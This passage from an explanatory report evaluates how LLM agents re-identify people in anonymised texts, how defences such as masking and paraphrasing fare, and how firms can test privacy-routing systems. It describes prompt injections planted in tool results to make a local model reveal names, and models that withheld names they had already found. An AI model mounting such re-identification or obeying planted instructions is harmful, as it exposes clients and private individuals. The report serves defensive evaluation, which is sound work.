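Wen and Li created a larger test based on 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. A language model wrote an invented interview for each person, using facts from web pages the person had linked to, and reviewers removed the direct identifiers. The best five of 15 attacker setups identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, from what they had learned in training. A provider therefore can't rule out identification just by keeping its model offline.

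They then tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one attacker had already solved. The table gives the average success of 12 attacker setups and of Kimi K3, one of the strongest.

| Defence | Average attacker | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking by Presidio | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Replacing identifying facts with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
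| Instructing the attacker not to identify anyone | 21.6% | 7.0% |

After Presidio's masking, at least one attacker still identified 85.3% of the people. Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because a job description combined with a project and a period of years contains few names to mask. Adding false facts worked better, but some attackers dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. False facts would also be dangerous for a lawyer to use, since the remote model would base its reasoning on them.

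The instruction mainly changes what the model writes, even though it looks like the best defence in the table. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. An untrusted provider could also delete the instruction.

Better rewriting can considerably reduce re-identification. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, began with 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that an attack had already linked to a person or a small group. After Presidio masked them, three attacking models still succeeded on 26, 27 and 40 of them. The paper's method uses web search to find out which details are identifying, then rewrites only those passages. Its best versions reduced the count to between zero and seven, but kept only 72% to 76% of the information a researcher would want, compared with about 96% for Presidio.

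These experiments don't measure the risk for an average text. The 53 interviews are about 4% of the 1,250 that Anthropic published, and Wen and Li's subjects all had a public presence online. A single request to a chatbot is also usually much shorter than an interview. But an AI provider normally knows who its customer is, an advantage these attackers lacked. If the customer is a lawyer, the provider only has to identify the lawyer's client, and court dockets list the cases in which a firm appears.

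### Linking one session to another

Leak rates are usually measured separately for each request or task, but a provider can combine everything that arrives from one account. Suppose 8,000 similar disputes are open in the courts, and the lawyer mentions the ferry engines on one day, the state on another and the month the contract ended on a third. If each clue fits one case in 20, each request alone leaves 400 possible cases. If the clues are also independent, the three together leave only one. If the provider also knows that the firm has 40 such cases, a single clue leaves about two.

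None of these clues has to be on a list of secrets, so all three requests could have a leak rate of zero, and their average would also be zero. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their training reward is weak against this kind of linkage.

Changing accounts protects users less than they might expect. Lermen and colleagues divided individual Reddit users' histories into two periods and tried to match the halves as if they belonged to different people. They also linked forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles and matched users across film communities. Their method uses a language model to summarise each profile, searches for similar summaries, and then has a model compare the best candidates. At best, it found 68% of the true matches, with 90% of its claimed matches correct, while an older technique found almost none.

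PAAC uses fresh placeholders for each task, so the provider can't follow one token from session to session, but it can still link sessions by the subject of the work. A firm could hide its account name by sending requests through an account shared with many other customers. It would then have to trust whoever ran that account, and the ferry engines would still recur in its requests.

Old requests can also become easier to identify as models improve. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, named 42.0% of the people in Wen and Li's 143 interviews. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even for its time, so this comparison exaggerates the speed of progress. Still, a firm that tests its redaction against today's models learns little about what an attacker could do with the same stored text in two years. This is a good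 reason for short retention periods, even for text that looks anonymous.

### What the law counts as anonymous

Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital can treat a record as de-identified in two ways. It can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates, account numbers and most locations smaller than a state, provided it has no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains. Or it can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Masking by category resembles the first method and has a similar weakness, because a rare disease and an unusual job may together identify a patient even though neither is on the list.

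The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such list. Data is personal if anyone could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and technology involved. *EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned comments from shareholders and creditors, which a banking authority had passed to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. The case fell under a parallel law for EU institutions that defines personal data in the same way. The EU Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for the sender, who can decode it, but not for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The sender must still tell the people concerned who will receive their data, because that duty depends on the sender's position, not the recipient's.

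A lawyer in the EU who replaces names with placeholders, but keeps the table matching them to the names, is still handling personal data. Whether the provider is also handling personal data depends on whether it could work out who the people are. When an agent can identify people for a few dollars each, it seems harder to argue that identification isn't reasonably likely.

Neither law was designed to protect a company's secrets. A request that hides every person's identity but reveals the lowest settlement Northshore Ferries would accept might satisfy both tests and still cause the company to lose its case.

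### Whether protection invites disclosure

A leak rate is a percentage of what the user enters, and a user who feels protected may enter more. Suppose a cautious lawyer types two sensitive facts into an unprotected chatbot, and both reach the provider. The firm then installs a rewriter labelled "private", with a leak rate of 7.5%, and the lawyer pastes in a file containing 50 sensitive facts. The expected number of leaked facts rises from two to 3.75. At this leak rate, the rewriter increases the expected number of leaked facts if it leads people to enter more than about 13 times as many sensitive facts.

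The leak tests of PAPILLON, PAAC and the *Need to Know* rewriter can't show whether people enter more private information when they believe a tool protects it. They used existing messages, synthetic messages or simulated customers, so the amount of private information did not depend on what anyone believed about the tool. A direct test would give two groups of users the same task and software, tell only one group that the software protects their privacy, and count the secrets each group enters. Until someone runs such a test on a particular filter, a firm that installs it should keep its rules about what staff may enter.

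### A better test

A firm can test a routing system on its own kind of work before trusting it with real clients. The test should cover the weaknesses described above:

1. Write about 200 realistic case files and plant invented facts in them, such as a settlement figure of $412,730 or a made-up company name. Put some in the user's request and others in emails and documents that only a tool will open. The firm then knows exactly what the secrets are, including those that first appear in a tool's results.
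2. Record everything that reaches the remote side over the whole task, including follow-up answers, tool calls, placeholder names and the choice of route. Search this transcript for the planted facts in any form.
3. Make a second version of each file that differs in one important fact, such as whether the client knew about the delay. Pick one version at random, run the task and have an attacker guess from the transcript which version it was. An attacker who learns nothing will be right half the time.
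4. Tell the attacker how the system works and who the customer is, allow web searches, and use more than one attacking model.
5. Run the local model alone on the same tasks, to see whether the leaks buy better answers. Also count how much harmless text the system hides.
6. Report the results separately for each kind of data, with error bars.

The paired files can reveal leaks that no word search can find. If the remote model narrows down a figure with yes/no questions, or the gate keeps only the more damaging version local, the attacker's guesses will improve even though the transcript contains none of the planted words. With 200 pairs, an attacker guessing at random would score between about 43% and 57% in most tests, so a score of 65% would be clear evidence of a leak.

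A test's result can change sharply when the attacker knows how the system works. Yuan and colleagues planted instructions in tool results to make PAAC's local model reveal names. On the family puzzles, when the attacks targeted the masking step, the local judge rejected at least 97% of the generic ones but only 15.7% of those written with knowledge of its prompts. A test with only the generic attacks would have made the judge look almost perfect. When the attacks targeted the judge, it rejected all of two generic kinds, 56.3% of a third and 37.7% of the informed attacks. In both tests the masking step stopped the remaining attacks and no names leaked, which is good evidence for having a second line of defence.

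A filter that deletes everything has a leak rate of zero, so an evaluation also needs to count how much harmless text a filter hides. In another comparison by Yuan and colleagues, search rules written by GPT-5 missed only 5.4% of the names in a collection of labelled texts, largely by masking any run of capitalised words. About 80% of what the rules masked as names were not names.

On the same texts, PAAC's overall leakage rate was 9.7%, but the rate was 0.5% for numbers, 14.6% for names and 23.4% for login credentials. A firm that looked only at the overall rate could miss that PAAC was weakest at protecting login credentials, which would let a thief into the firm's accounts.

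Error bars should be calculated from the number of files, not the number of secrets, because misses within one file are not independent. If 10% of 200 files leak something, the margin of error is about four points. With 20 files, the size of PAAC's sample of research tasks, it is about 13 points. Yuan and colleagues report the spread over three runs of the same tasks, which measures how much results vary between runs but not how much they depend on the choice of tasks.

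Attacking 200 transcripts would cost at most $800 for each attacking model, at the $1 to $4 per attempt that Lermen and colleagues paid. Writing realistic files would probably cost a firm more, but the firm could reuse them whenever it changed the local model, the remote model or the kind of work it sends out.
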